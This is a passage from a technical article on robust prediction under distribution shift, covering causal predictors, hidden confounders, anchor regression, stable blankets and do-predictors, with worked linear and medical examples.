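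| Slope of 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At every t, including t = 0, the causal function does worse than ordinary regression and both methods that use A. Larger shifts increase its disadvantage, whereas large shifts of X favoured the causal function before.

If the confounder H can shift without limit, the linear minimax predictor has a slope of 3, because a one-unit rise in H raises X by one unit and Y by three, one through X and two directly. The effect of X on Y is only 1, so anyone who used the slope to decide whether to change X would expect three times the real effect.

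If X and H can both shift without limit, every linear predictor with a single covariate has infinite worst-case risk, because keeping the risk finite requires a slope of 1 under shifts of X and a slope of 3 under shifts of H.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example of how a confounder might shift. They consider predicting bike rentals from temperature when humidity, which affects both, was not recorded. One period may be more humid than another, so they think it worthwhile to seek robustness to shifts in humidity.

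Reddy and colleagues simulate a more extreme case, in which the average value of the confounder differs greatly between environments. Y increases with X within each environment, but a linear regression on the pooled data has a negative slope. Invariant risk minimisation and two other methods designed for new environments give similar results. The regression recovers the positive relationship when its inputs also include summary statistics of X for each environment, such as the mean.

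The model of Rothenhäusler and colleagues shows why this helps. The mean of X in the test environment is t, which an analyst can estimate from unlabelled cases. The predictor 2·X + t has a risk of 3 for every t, which is lower than the worst-case risk of any fixed slope. But the analyst has to be right about where the shift came from. If a shift in X's own equation had caused the same change in the mean of X, the risk of this predictor would be 3 + 4t², and the causal function's would be 5.

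Reddy and colleagues conclude that hidden confounders shifted between environments in eight real tabular datasets, including ones on food stamps, income, hospital readmission and diabetes. In all eight, the distributions of the covariates and the outcome differed between environments, as did the distribution of each given the other. Shifts in hidden confounders could produce this pattern, but it would also appear if the environments differed in both their covariates and their outcome equations, as states with different food-stamp rules do.

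The sizes of their estimates are also hard to interpret. They use mutual information to measure changes in the outcome given the covariates. For a yes-or-no outcome, this can't exceed one bit, but their estimate for food stamps is 2.1. The datasets are better evidence that the distribution of Y given the covariates changes than of why it changes.

### Measuring the omitted cause

If the analyst measures humidity, H, it is another observed parent of Y, and a humid summer is an intervention on a covariate. The predictor X + 2H then has a risk of 1 under any shift of X or H, and the theorem for the case without hidden confounders applies.

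The same reply applies to some interventions on the outcome. Suppose a hospital introduces a drug that lowers every patient's severity, Y, by d. This is a shift of Y in a model without the drug, but in a model that includes the drug, it is an intervention on one of Y's parents and leaves the equation for Y unchanged. Whether an intervention is on the outcome therefore depends partly on which variables the analyst chose to include.

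An omitted cause can make predictions from the observed parents unreliable even if it isn't a confounder. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* divides the parents into observed parents and unobserved parents U. The distribution of Y given only the observed parents averages over U, so it can change whenever the distribution of U given those parents does. In the drug example, drug use may be unrelated to exposure within every hospital, while the share of patients on the drug still differs between hospitals.

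Adding the missing variable works only if it varied in the training data. If no patient in that data took the drug, the added column is all zeros, and a model can't learn the drug's effect from it.

Often the analyst can measure only a proxy, a variable that tracks the confounder with some error. Suppose there are k humidity sensors, each reporting H plus independent noise of variance one. To protect against unlimited shifts of both X and H, a linear predictor has to put weight 1 on X and a total weight of 2 on the sensors. It does best to weight the sensors equally, and its risk is then

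1 + 4/k

With k noisy sensors, the worst-case risk is 1 + 4/k, so one sensor lowers it from infinity to 5, four lower it to 2, and forty to 1.1. Adding proxies also reduced the squared error in simulations by Reddy and colleagues. They argue that no finite set of covariates or proxies can fully resolve the problem. This is right for noisy sensors, since 1 + 4/k never reaches 1, though the remaining loss can be small. It wouldn't hold if the confounder could be measured exactly.

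Proxies are usually not parents of Y, so including them brings back the problem that made X2 unsafe in the running example. If all the sensors drift by an amount s, the risk rises by 4s². Whether to include them depends on whether the humidity or the sensors are more likely to change.

### What training data cannot verify

All these conditions concern environments in which the predictor hasn't yet been used, so the training data can't establish them. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out that if several sets of covariates pass the test on the training data and only some will still be invariant later, the analyst can't tell from those data which ones.

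One might hope that a relation which holds in every training environment will at least hold in environments that lie between them. An example from Gnecco and colleagues shows that it may not. Let

X := Z + v
Y := v + u

where v and u are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Here X has no effect on Y, so the causal function is zero, with a risk of 2/3. The training data come from two environments, Z = −1 and Z = 1. In the first X is always negative and in the second it is always positive, apart from the boundary at zero. An analyst can therefore predict X + 1 when X is negative and X − 1 when X is positive. This recovers v exactly. The error is u in both environments, so the predictor passes any test of invariance and has half the causal function's risk.

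In a new environment with Z = 0, all values of X lie within the range of the training data, but the predictor is off by one unit in every case, in addition to u. Its risk is 4/3, twice that of the causal function. The invariance held only for the two values of Z in the training data.

Unlabelled data from the test environment may not settle the matter either. In the running example, suppose the average laboratory reading has gone up by d while exposure looks the same as before. Either the machine has drifted or the patients are sicker. The joint distribution of X1 and X2 is identical in both cases, but the risks are not:

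| What happened | Risk using X1 | Risk using X2 | Risk using 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine drifted by d | 1 | 1 + d² | 0.5 + 0.25d² |
| Severity rose by d | 1 + d² | 1 | 0.5 + 0.25d² |

If T contains only these two environments, the linear minimax predictor is ordinary regression, which gives the two explanations equal weight. At d = 10 its worst-case risk is 25.5, compared with 101 for either X1 or X2 alone. If d has no limit, every linear predictor has infinite worst-case risk. The case for X1 therefore depends on believing that the machine is what changes, and that belief has to come from knowledge of laboratories and illnesses.

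*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* warns that causal graphs of real systems are often misspecified or incomplete, and that a single shift may affect both the causes and the effects of a disease. For example, an epidemic could simultaneously change people's exposure, the severity of their illness and how laboratories process samples.

A few outcomes from the new environment help much more than further analysis of the old ones. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues note that invariance in the test environment can be tested once labelled examples from it are available. In the running example, the parent predictor's average error over 16 new patients has a standard error of 0.25. If the new strain has raised severity by one unit, that average will usually be about four standard errors from zero, whereas a drifting machine would leave it near zero.

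## Which predictor is best when shifts are bounded?

Many shifts are bounded. For example, a laboratory that recalibrates its machine every month will see only a little drift. If the interventions in T only shift the covariates and we can bound the size of the shifts, the best predictor usually lies between ordinary regression and the causal function. In linear models, we can calculate exactly where it lies.

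### How much weight should the laboratory reading get?

In the running example, let the machine's drift s have mean zero and a variance of at most V, so that X2 := Y + n + s. We only need to consider predictors of the form

X1 + w·(X2 − X1)

where the weights on the two covariates add up to one. With any other total, the error would also contain a multiple of X1. Since X1 is independent of the rest of the error, this could only increase the risk.

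The error of this predictor is (1 − w)e − wn − ws. When the drift has its largest variance V, the risk is

(1 − w)² + w²(1 + V)

Smaller drifts give a smaller risk, so this is the worst-case risk. It is lowest at w = 1/(2 + V), where it equals (1 + V)/(2 + V).

| Largest drift variance V | Minimax weight on X2 | Its risk without drift | Its worst-case risk | Worst-case risk of ordinary regression |
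|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 98 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 25 |

The parent predictor has a risk of 1 in every row, so it is not minimax for any finite V. But the possible improvement shrinks as V grows, from 10% at V = 8 to 1% at V = 98, where the drift's standard deviation is about ten times that of the outcome's own noise. An analyst who expects drift that large loses very little by dropping X2, and no longer needs to know V.

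Shifts of X1 still make no difference, even if they have no limit, because the weights add up to one.

The same weight is the best linear choice if the drift is a fixed amount between −√V and √V, because the risk depends on s only through its mean square. If the noise and the drift are Gaussian, no nonlinear predictor does better, because the linear predictor with this weight is the conditional mean of Y when the drift has variance V. If the drift is fixed, a nonlinear predictor can do somewhat better.

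### The same calculation with a hidden confounder

The calculation is similar for the confounded model of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, in which X := A + H + noise and Y := X + 2H + noise. In the test environment a fixed value t replaces A, and we now suppose that t² is at most V. A predictor with slope 1 + d has risk

5 − 4d + (2 + t²)d²

The worst case is t² = V. The best choice is then d = 2/(V + 2), so the minimax slope is 1 + 2/(V + 2) and its worst-case risk is 5 − 4/(V + 2).

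With no shift the slope is 2 and the risk is 3. As V increases, the slope falls towards the causal coefficient of 1, and the worst-case risk rises towards 5, which is the causal function's risk under every shift of X.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues let A be −1 or 1 with equal probability in the training data. Ordinary regression, with a slope of 5/3, is then the minimax predictor for V = 1, so it has the lowest worst-case error of any linear predictor for shifts as large as those in training. It is more accurate than the causal coefficient until the shift reaches 2, twice the largest shift in training.

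### A formula for linear models

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, give a formula that covers both examples. Their model is

X = A + η
Y = βᵀX + ξ

where β contains the causal coefficients and A is the shift in the covariates. The noise terms η and ξ have the same joint distribution in every environment and are independent of A. They may be correlated with each other, either because of a hidden confounder or because some covariates are effects of Y. The model doesn't allow shifts of Y or of the confounder.

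With several covariates, the bound on the shifts has to be a matrix M instead of a single number. The requirement is that

E[(uᵀA)²] ≤ uᵀMu for every vector u

so M limits the mean square of the shift in every direction, and the limit can be different for different directions.

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of η, and let ρ be the vector of covariances between η and ξ. The error of a predictor bᵀX is ξ − (b − β)ᵀ(A + η). Squaring it, averaging, and putting in the largest allowed shift gives the worst-case risk:

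(b − β)ᵀ(Σ + M)(b − β) − 2(b − β)ᵀρ + E[ξ²]

This is a quadratic function of b, and its minimum is at

b = β + (Σ + M)⁻¹ρ

The second term corrects the causal coefficients using the information the covariates carry about ξ, and M reduces this correction. In the confounded example, Σ and ρ are both 2 and M is V, which gives the slope 1 + 2/(V + 2) again. The lowest worst-case risk is E[ξ²] − ρᵀ(Σ + M)⁻¹ρ, so the causal function is minimax only when ρ is zero or in the limit of large shifts.

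If M is zero, the formula gives the ordinary regression for an unshifted environment. If M grows without limit in every direction, the correction goes to zero, so b approaches β, which matches the result for unbounded shifts.

If M grows only in some directions, part of the correction can remain. In the example from Gnecco and colleagues, the outside variable always moves X1 and X2 by equal amounts. The formula then converges to the boosted control function, 1.5·X1 − 0.5·X2, rather than the causal function, X1.

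M has to describe the total movement of the covariates, including any knock-on effects. In the running example, a shift of X1 also moves X2 by the same amount. An analyst who set independent limits for the two covariates would get weights that no longer add up to one.

An analyst may know roughly how large the shifts can be and in which directions. If the analyst has unlabelled data from the test environment, Kostin and colleagues suggest setting M to E[XXᵀ], the matrix of mean squares and products of the test covariates. This choice is more cautious than necessary because it also includes the ordinary variation Σ. In the confounded example with t = 2, it would give V = 6 instead of 4 and a slope of 1.25 instead of 1.33. The analyst can correct this by estimating Σ from an unshifted training environment and subtracting it.

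The formula also contains β and ρ, which pose a harder problem. With a hidden confounder, the training data may not be enough to identify either of them.

### Anchor regression

Anchor regression, the method of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, finds the minimax predictor for a certain set of shifts without first estimating β or ρ. It needs an anchor, an observed variable A that nothing else in the system influences, such as the hospital a patient comes from, the day of a measurement or the batch of an experiment. The method uses the anchor for fitting but not for prediction.

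Let r = Y − bᵀX be the error of a candidate predictor, with all variables centred at zero. Regressing r on A splits it into the fitted part P(r), which A predicts, and the remainder r − P(r). Anchor regression chooses b to minimise

E[(r − P(r))²] + γ·E[P(r)²]

where γ is a tuning parameter that the analyst sets. If A is a label for the environment, P(r) is the average error in that environment. The first term is then the variance of the errors within environments, and the second penalises predictors that are consistently too high in some hospitals and too low in others.

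Three values of γ give well-known methods.

- At γ = 0, the differences between environments don't count at all. This is called partialling out, and amounts to subtracting each environment's averages from X and Y before regressing.
- At γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the method is ordinary least squares.
- As γ goes to infinity, the method approaches instrumental variables regression, which makes the errors as unpredictable from A as possible.

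Instrumental variables regression recovers the causal coefficients if A affects Y only through X, is unrelated to the hidden confounder, and moves X in enough directions. In the confounded example, changing A from −1 to 1 raises the average of X by 2 and the average of Y by 2. The ratio of the change in Y to the change in X is 1, which is the causal coefficient. H doesn't affect this ratio because H has the same average at both values of A.

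The next table applies these methods to that example. Rothenhäusler and colleagues use a shift of 1.8 as their test case.

| γ | Method | Slope | Risk at t = 0 | Risk at t = 1.8 | Risk at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Partialling out | 2 | 3 | 6.2 | 103 |
| 1 | Ordinary least squares | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 47.7 |
| 5 | Anchor regression | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 12.2 |
| ∞ | Instrumental variables | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

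At t = 1.8, a slope of 1.38 gives the lowest possible risk, 4.24. This slope is the anchor regression solution for γ = 3.24. None of the three standard methods achieves that risk.

Fitting the model takes only ordinary regression software. The analyst multiplies each environment's averages of X and Y by √γ, leaves each case's deviations from those averages unchanged, and runs least squares on the result. With γ = 4, the averages of X in the two groups move from −1 and 1 to −2 and 2. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the transformed data as artificial data from a stronger intervention.

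Econometricians had long used the same family of estimators as anchor regression, under the name k-class estimators, to estimate causal coefficients. Anchor regression uses them for prediction, which has different requirements. *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* points out that anchor regression almost always gives a unique estimate even with fewer anchors than covariates, whereas two-stage least squares, the usual instrumental variables estimator, does not.

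### Why the penalty equals a worst-case risk

Theorem 1 of Rothenhäusler and colleagues states that, for every linear predictor, the anchor regression objective is exactly equal to its worst-case risk over a set of shifts. The theorem assumes a linear model for X, Y and the hidden variables H. In the training data, the anchor adds a shift δ to these variables, and δ is a linear function of A. In the test environment some other shift v takes its place. The set contains every v for which

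(uᵀv)² ≤ γ·E[(uᵀδ)²] for every vector u

The new shift in each direction may be up to √γ times the root mean square of the training shifts in that direction.

The proof has three steps.

1. Because the model is linear, the error of any predictor bᵀX under a shift v has the form qᵀ(ε + v). Here ε contains the noise terms, and the vector q depends on b and on the coefficients of the model. The noise has mean zero and is independent of the shift, so the risk is E[(qᵀε)²] + (qᵀv)².
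2. By the definition of the set, (qᵀv)² is at most γ·E[(qᵀδ)²], and some shift in the set reaches this value. The worst-case risk is therefore E[(qᵀε)²] + γ·E[(qᵀδ)²].
3. In the training data the error is qᵀε + qᵀδ. The anchor predicts the second part and has no relation to the first. So E[(qᵀε)²] is the first term of the anchor regression objective, and E[(qᵀδ)²] is the mean square that γ multiplies.

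The analyst doesn't need to know q, the causal coefficients, or even which variables the anchor acts on, because regressing the errors on A separates the two parts. The theorem also holds for random shifts whose mean square is bounded.

In the confounded example, δ moves X by −1 or 1, so the set consists of all shifts t of X with t² ≤ γ. The objective for a slope of 1 + d is 5 − 4d + (2 + γ)d², which is the earlier worst-case risk with γ in place of V.

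*CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) proves the theorem under the weaker assumption that the noise is uncorrelated with the anchor, so some environments can be noisier than others. But the guarantee then applies to noise averaged over all the training environments. A hospital with both a large shift and unusually variable patients can therefore have a risk above the bound, even though its shift is in the set.

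An analyst can minimise the same objective for nonlinear predictors, but the theorem doesn't carry over. Rothenhäusler and colleagues only conjecture that the results will be similar.

### The anchor determines which shifts count

In anchor regression, the anchor can act on Y or the hidden confounder as well as on the covariates, and the guarantee then covers shifts of those variables too. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) stresses that the method is sensible even when the main assumptions of instrumental variables regression fail. But the coefficients then no longer have a causal interpretation, according to *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025).

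The running example shows how much anchor regression's weights depend on which variable the anchor shifts. Suppose the training data come from several hospitals that differ only in the calibration of the machine, the severity of the illness at a given exposure, or the amount of exposure. These differences add a shift with variance one to the equation for X2, Y or X1, respectively. Anchor regression then puts the following weight on X2 and the rest on X1.

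| γ | Machines differ | Severity differs | Exposure differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| ∞ | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

If the machines differ, a larger γ moves the predictor towards the causal parent. If severity differs, a larger γ moves it towards the child, which was the minimax choice under unlimited shifts of Y. If only exposure differs, γ has no effect, because predictors whose weights add up to one already handle any shift of exposure. In that case, even a very large γ gives no protection against a machine that drifts.

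Bühlmann compares γ to a radius. Other robust methods often use a measure of distance between distributions and protect against every distribution within a certain distance of the training data. In anchor regression, the observed differences between environments determine the shape of the set of distributions it protects against, and γ determines only the set's size.

The set of shifts that anchor regression protects against can be very narrow. In one example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, a single anchor always moves the confounder twice as much as it moves a covariate, so the guarantee covers only shifts in that proportion, however large γ is. Kostin and colleagues prove that when the test environment has large shifts in directions missing from the training data, anchor regression usually has a higher worst-case risk than the best achievable, for any γ. Adding more anchors widens the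 set, but Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that anchors for shifts that will never occur make the predictor too conservative.

### Choosing the tuning parameter

Under the theorem, an analyst who wants to protect against shifts up to three times as large as those in the training data sets γ to 9. Ordinary least squares, with γ = 1, protects against shifts as large as those in training, a robustness guarantee that *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) also notes. This may help explain why least squares is often hard to beat when the new environments resemble the old ones.

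"The same size" refers to an average over environments, so it can be misleading when large shifts are rare. In an example from Londschien, 90% of the training data have a shift of size 1 in the first covariate, and the other 10% have a shift of size 3 in the second. The mean squared shift is 0.9 in both covariates. Covering the rare shifts requires a γ of at least 9/0.9 = 10. But this also protects against shifts of size 3 in the first covariate, which never shifted by more than 1 in the training data.

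Londschien's remedy is to replace the average squared error in the penalty with its average over the worst-affected fraction of the data, for example the worst 10%. This version has its own exact worst-case guarantee, which in the example covers the rare shifts with γ = 1. The resulting predictor has a risk of 3.45 in the common environments and 2.45 in the rare ones, compared with 3.68 and 2.74 for anchor regression with γ = 10. There is no such gain if the shifts follow a Gaussian or another elliptical distribution, because changing γ in ordinary anchor regression then gives the same predictors with less sampling error.

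Small environments limit how much protection a large γ can give. An average over N patients contains random error, so part of the penalty applies to noise. Londschien calculates that with N patients in every environment, the effective γ can't exceed N. With ten patients from each hospital, even an infinite γ therefore protects only against shifts up to about √10, or 3.2, times as large as those in training.

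If the analyst has no size of shift in mind, Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend choosing γ by cross-validation. The analyst leaves out whole environments, fits the model to the rest for several values of γ, and picks the value with the lowest error at, say, the 90th percentile of the left-out environments. For Gaussian data, each γ corresponds exactly to one such percentile. Cross-validation works only if future environments differ in much the same way as the past ones did. Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against making γ infinite, because the direction and strength of the shifts usually change somewhat.

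### How far from the causal function can a better predictor be?

The proof for unbounded shifts used the bound D ≤ 4·E[ξ²], where D is the mean squared difference between the causal function and any predictor whose worst-case risk is no larger than the causal function's. Christiansen and colleagues state this bound separately as Proposition 3.3.

In the running example ξ is e, so the bound is 4. A predictor can reach this bound if the machine is perfect, so that X2 always equals Y, and T contains only the training distribution. In that case, X1 + 2·(X2 − X1) has an error of −e, so its risk is the same as that of using X1 alone. Its predictions differ from X1 by 2e, which has a mean square of 4.

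The minimax predictors in this section are much closer to the causal function. In the linear formula, the mean squared difference from that function under the largest shift equals the reduction in worst-case risk, so it can't exceed E[ξ²]. In the running example, this difference is 1/(2 + V), which is at most 0.5.

The bound, which Christiansen and colleagues describe as related to the strength of the confounding, also includes the outcome's own noise. With no confounding and only noise in Y, any predictor that matches the causal function's worst-case risk must make the same predictions as the causal function, yet the bound is still four times the noise variance. The bound also limits the difference between predictions, not coefficients, so if the covariates barely vary, two predictors can have very different slopes and still agree closely on every case.

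### What if the assumed bound is wrong?

A minimax predictor is sure to match the causal function's worst-case risk only if the assumed set of interventions contains the real set. Christiansen and colleagues prove this in Proposition 3.4. The guarantee holds because the causal function has risk E[ξ²] under every intervention, the minimax predictor's worst-case risk over the assumed set is no higher, and removing interventions from a set can't increase the largest risk.

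The guarantee can fail when the real set contains interventions the analyst did not assume. For example, in a linear model with a positive covariance between X and ξ, an analyst might assume that X shifts upward by between 0 and K. The minimax slope then differs from the causal slope, so beyond K the minimax predictor's risk eventually grows with the square of the shift, while the causal function's risk stays constant. In the confounded example, an analyst who plans for t² ≤ 5 but encounters a shift of 10 has a risk of 12.2, compared with 5 for the causal function.

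However, an analyst who uses the minimax predictor can underestimate the squared size of the shifts by half and still do no worse than with the causal function. In both examples, the minimax predictor for a bound of V does at least as well as the causal function until the actual variance or squared shift exceeds 2V + 2. The analyst who planned for t² ≤ 5 is therefore no worse off up to t² = 12, or a shift of about 3.5. More generally, the linear formula implies that the minimax predictor for M is at least as good as the causal function against all shifts within the bound 2M + Σ.

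The margin applies only to shifts. If the laboratory machine breaks and prints the constant a for every patient, the predictor with weight w on X2 has a risk of 1 + w²(1 + a²), which is higher than the parent predictor's risk of 1. With a = 3, the risk is 3.5 for ordinary regression but 1.1 for the predictor designed for V = 8, which puts less weight on X2. An analyst who expects mild drift but can't rule out an occasional breakdown might therefore choose a smaller weight than the drift alone would justify.

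Overestimating the shifts also has a cost, but a limited one. Suppose the analyst of the running example plans for a drift variance of V when the true maximum is V′. Compared with the best possible choice, the worst-case risk is higher by

(V′ − V)² / ((2 + V)²(2 + V′))

If the analyst plans for a variance of 98 and there is no drift, the risk is 0.98 instead of 0.5. If the analyst plans for no drift and the variance is 98, the risk is 25 instead of 0.99. Even an infinite V, which means using X1 alone, adds at most 0.5 to the worst-case risk, but the risk added by setting V too low has no upper limit.

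## Can a predictor safely use more than the parents?

Dropping X2 makes sense only if someone might interfere with it. Many effects of an outcome are hard to tamper with, and ignoring them makes predictions less accurate without adding any protection.

Suppose the hospital also takes a reading from a bedside device:

X3 := Y + k

where k is independent noise with variance one. The laboratory keeps its own machine calibrated, so the equation for X2 never changes. But anyone might drop, reset or replace the bedside device. T therefore contains all interventions on X1 and X3, and none on X2.

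Given X1, the two readings are equally good measurements of Y. On unshifted data the best predictor gives all three covariates the same weight.

| Intervention | Risk using X1 alone | Risk using 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 | Risk using (X1 + X2 + X3)/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Shift X3 by noise of variance V | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 + 0.11V |
| Set X3 to the value a | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 + 0.11a² |

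X1 and X2 are an invariant set under these interventions, so the earlier proof works with C = {X1, X2}. If T contains an intervention that randomises X3, no linear predictor has a worst-case risk below 0.5, and with Gaussian noise no nonlinear predictor does either. The parent predictor's worst-case risk is 1. The optimality results for the parent predictor assume interventions on every other covariate, or at least on every child of Y.

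### Which covariates belong in the set?

Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, define a set called the stable blanket, which consists of:

- the parents of Y;
- the children of Y that are neither targets of interventions nor descendants of another child that is;
- the other parents of those children.

A safe predictor must include any parents that interventions can target. *Active Invariant Causal Prediction* (2020) proves that every set whose invariance follows from the causal graph contains all the parents that interventions target directly. In the example, X2 alone is not enough, because a reading of 3 calls for a different prediction once exposure has gone up.

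The safe children carry information about e, the part of Y that its parents don't explain, and those children's other parents help to interpret it. Suppose the temperature of the laboratory, W, also affects its machine, so that X2 := Y + W + n, and W has variance one and is unrelated to the illness. W alone doesn't help predict Y, but X2 − W equals Y + n, so a predictor that includes W has a risk of 0.5 again, while the best one using only X1 and X2 has a risk of 0.67. If the variance of W rises to 10, the risk of the predictor without W rises to 1.67, while the risk of the one with W stays at 0.5.

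A safe predictor has to exclude any child of the target that people can intervene on, along with all of that child's descendants. For example, a nurse's note copied from the bedside device contains the device's errors. *Active Invariant Causal Prediction* shows that no set containing a descendant of such a child passes the graphical test for invariance. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) finds the same three groups of variables by searching for the largest useful invariant set.

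Without interventions, the stable blanket is the Markov blanket, the smallest set of covariates that makes all the others uninformative about Y. If interventions can act on every variable except Y, the stable blanket is just the set of Y's parents.

Pfister and colleagues proved that the stable blanket has the lowest average error among invariant sets. Kühne and colleagues proved the stronger result that, in every environment, regression on the stable blanket has the lowest risk of any predictor that avoids the tampered children and their descendants. The other covariates such a predictor could use add no information about Y once the stable blanket is known. The stable blanket therefore does at least as well as the parents in every environment, however weak the interventions are.

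Ordinary regression approaches the same answer if the training environments differ enough. When X3 shifts with variance V across the training data, least squares gives it a weight of 1/(3 + 2V), which is 0.33 at V = 0 and 0.005 at V = 98. Pfister and colleagues prove that in linear models the weights on all variables outside the stable blanket go to zero as the interventions get stronger. If future drift in X3 can't exceed V, the small remaining weight is worth keeping, for the reasons in the previous section.

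The comparison with the parent predictor assumes that both predictors face the same environment. If people react to the predictor, changing it may also change the environment. Kühne and colleagues construct a case in which the parent predictor has the lower risk, 2/9 compared with 1/4 for the stable-blanket predictor, because each provokes a different response. They also prove that this reversal can't happen if people only want to raise or lower their own predictions at some cost, or if they want to make the predictor as inaccurate as possible.

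It isn't always obvious which covariates people can tamper with. Kühne and colleagues describe companies in the United States that, for a fee, add a loan applicant to a stranger's old and well-kept credit card account. The account's history then appears on the applicant's record, although the applicant is no more likely to repay. By one estimate they cite, a single account moves 28% of "subprime" borrowers into a better credit category. FICO, which develops credit scores, announced in 2007 that its next model would exclude these accounts. After warnings that this might break a rule about accounts shared by spouses, it only reduced their weight. Excluding the accounts doesn't measurably change overall accuracy, but it reduces accuracy for applicants with at most two accounts of their own.

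Hidden confounders complicate the choice further. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) extends the idea to models with hidden confounders and gives an assumption about the interventions that guarantees a stable blanket exists. Without such an assumption, there may be several candidate sets and no best one. In an example from Kühne and colleagues, X1 := aY + noise is a child of Y, X2 is a covariate that shifts, and X3 := X2 + noise. Hidden variables link the noise of X1 to that of X2, and the noise of Y to that of X3. Both {X1} and {X2, X3} are invariant, but their union is not. The risk is 1/(1 + a²) for {X1} and 3/4 for {X2, X3}, so the better choice depends on a, which the graph doesn't show. A predictor that combines X1 with the difference X3 − X2 has a lower risk than either set, 3/(3a² + 4) in every environment.

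### Using a variable without trusting how it arose

A variable that has been intervened on can still be useful as context. In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018) consider diagnosing lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Doctors also prescribe aspirin to smokers, who have a higher risk of cancer, but the data don't record smoking and the prescription policy differs between hospitals. The only set of covariates that gives an invariant prediction is the empty set. A prediction that uses aspirin use depends on the local policy, and so does one based on chest pain alone, because how strongly chest pain indicates cancer depends on how many patients take aspirin.

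Their solution is to predict as though someone had assigned aspirin from outside the system:

P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) · P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

The formula uses aspirin to interpret the pain but does not treat it as a sign that the patient smokes. Neither factor on the right-hand side depends on the prescription policy.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, study these predictors in models without hidden confounders. They divide the covariates into stable variables, whose equations never change, and mutable ones, whose equations can change arbitrarily. For any subset S′ of the stable variables there is a predictor

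f(x) = E[Y | S′, do(mutable variables)]

When S′ contains all the stable variables, the probability of each outcome y is proportional to the product of the equation for Y and the equations for the stable variables. The product excludes the equations for the mutable variables, but the values of those variables can still appear as inputs to the other equations.

Here is a linear example. Suppose a doctor chooses a drug dose D after seeing how ill the patient is, and the laboratory reading comes afterwards:

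X2 := Y − D + n

Dosing policies differ between hospitals, so D is a mutable child of Y and X2 is downstream of it. The stable blanket therefore contains only X1, and predicting from it gives a risk of 1. But X2 + D equals Y + n under every policy, so the predictor 0.5·X1 + 0.5·(X2 + D) always has an error of 0.5e − 0.5n and a risk of 0.5. Assuming Gaussian noise, this is the do-predictor with all stable variables. It is also minimax if some hospital might choose doses at random, since no predictor can have a risk below 0.5 at such a hospital.

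*A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) compares such methods by how much information they discard. Selecting an invariant set can discard both D and X2. Intervening on D discards only the equation for D. A counterfactual calculation can remove a single parent's influence within an equation and keep the rest.

### When is it best to use all the stable variables?

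Liu and colleagues prove that, under a graphical condition, using all the stable variables gives the smallest worst-case risk among the do-predictors (Theorem 4.1). The condition is that Y is not a direct cause of any descendant of its mutable children, other than those children themselves.

The bedside device meets the condition because it has no descendants. The drug example doesn't, because the reading X2 is both a descendant of the dose and a child of Y.

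Under this condition, the do-predictor is provably an ordinary regression. To turn the product of equations into probabilities, we divide by its total over all values of y, so any factor that doesn't contain y cancels. If Y has no direct effect on W, the factors for W all cancel, and the mutable children drop out with them because they are inputs only to those factors. This leaves the distribution of Y given the covariates that are neither mutable children nor their descendants. These covariates form an invariant set.

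Liu and colleagues then apply the theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, but that theorem's class of distributions can again include some that no intervention on the mutable variables would produce. Kühne and colleagues prove the result for the interventions themselves, under the same graphical condition and among all predictors. Their proof requires that for every environment in T there is another in which independent noise replaces each tampered child of Y and all other equations stay the same. In that second environment, as in the earlier proofs, the other covariates do not improve the prediction.

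They also prove that for every graph that violates the condition, there is some model in which another predictor has a lower squared error than the stable blanket in every environment. The drug example is one such case.

### Why less information can be safer

Liu and colleagues show that when the condition fails, using all the stable variables isn't always best, even though they contain the most information that doesn't depend on the policy. Their counterexample has the same graph as the drug example, but all three variables are binary.

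Suppose Y is a disease that affects one person in a thousand. The mutable variable is whether a patient gets a good or faulty test kit, and the stable variable is the test result. A good kit gives the right answer 99.9% of the time for both sick and healthy people, while a faulty kit gives a random answer. The kit a patient gets can depend on whether the patient is sick.

The do-predictor that uses the test result gives these probabilities of disease:

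- 0.5 after a positive result from a good kit;
- about 0.000001 after a negative result from a good kit;
- 0.001 after any result from a faulty kit.

The alternative uses no stable variables and predicts 0.001 for everyone. The paper's appendix has misprints in its list of probabilities, so the risks below are recalculated using the values that fit its argument.

| Who gets a good kit | Risk using the test result | Risk predicting 0.001 for everyone |
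|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.00050 | 0.00100 |
| Only sick people | 0.00025 | 0.00100 |
| Nobody | 0.00100 | 0.00100 |
| Only healthy people | 0.00125 | 0.00100 |

In the last row, every sick patient gets a faulty kit, so the test never helps find the disease. But one healthy person in a thousand gets a false positive from a good kit, and the predictor then assigns that person a 50% chance of disease. This makes the worst-case risk about 25% higher than if the predictor ignored the test.

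Predicting 0.001 for everyone is minimax among all predictors, not just the two in the table. If nobody gets a good kit, the kit and the result give no information about the disease, so no predictor can have a risk below 0.00100.

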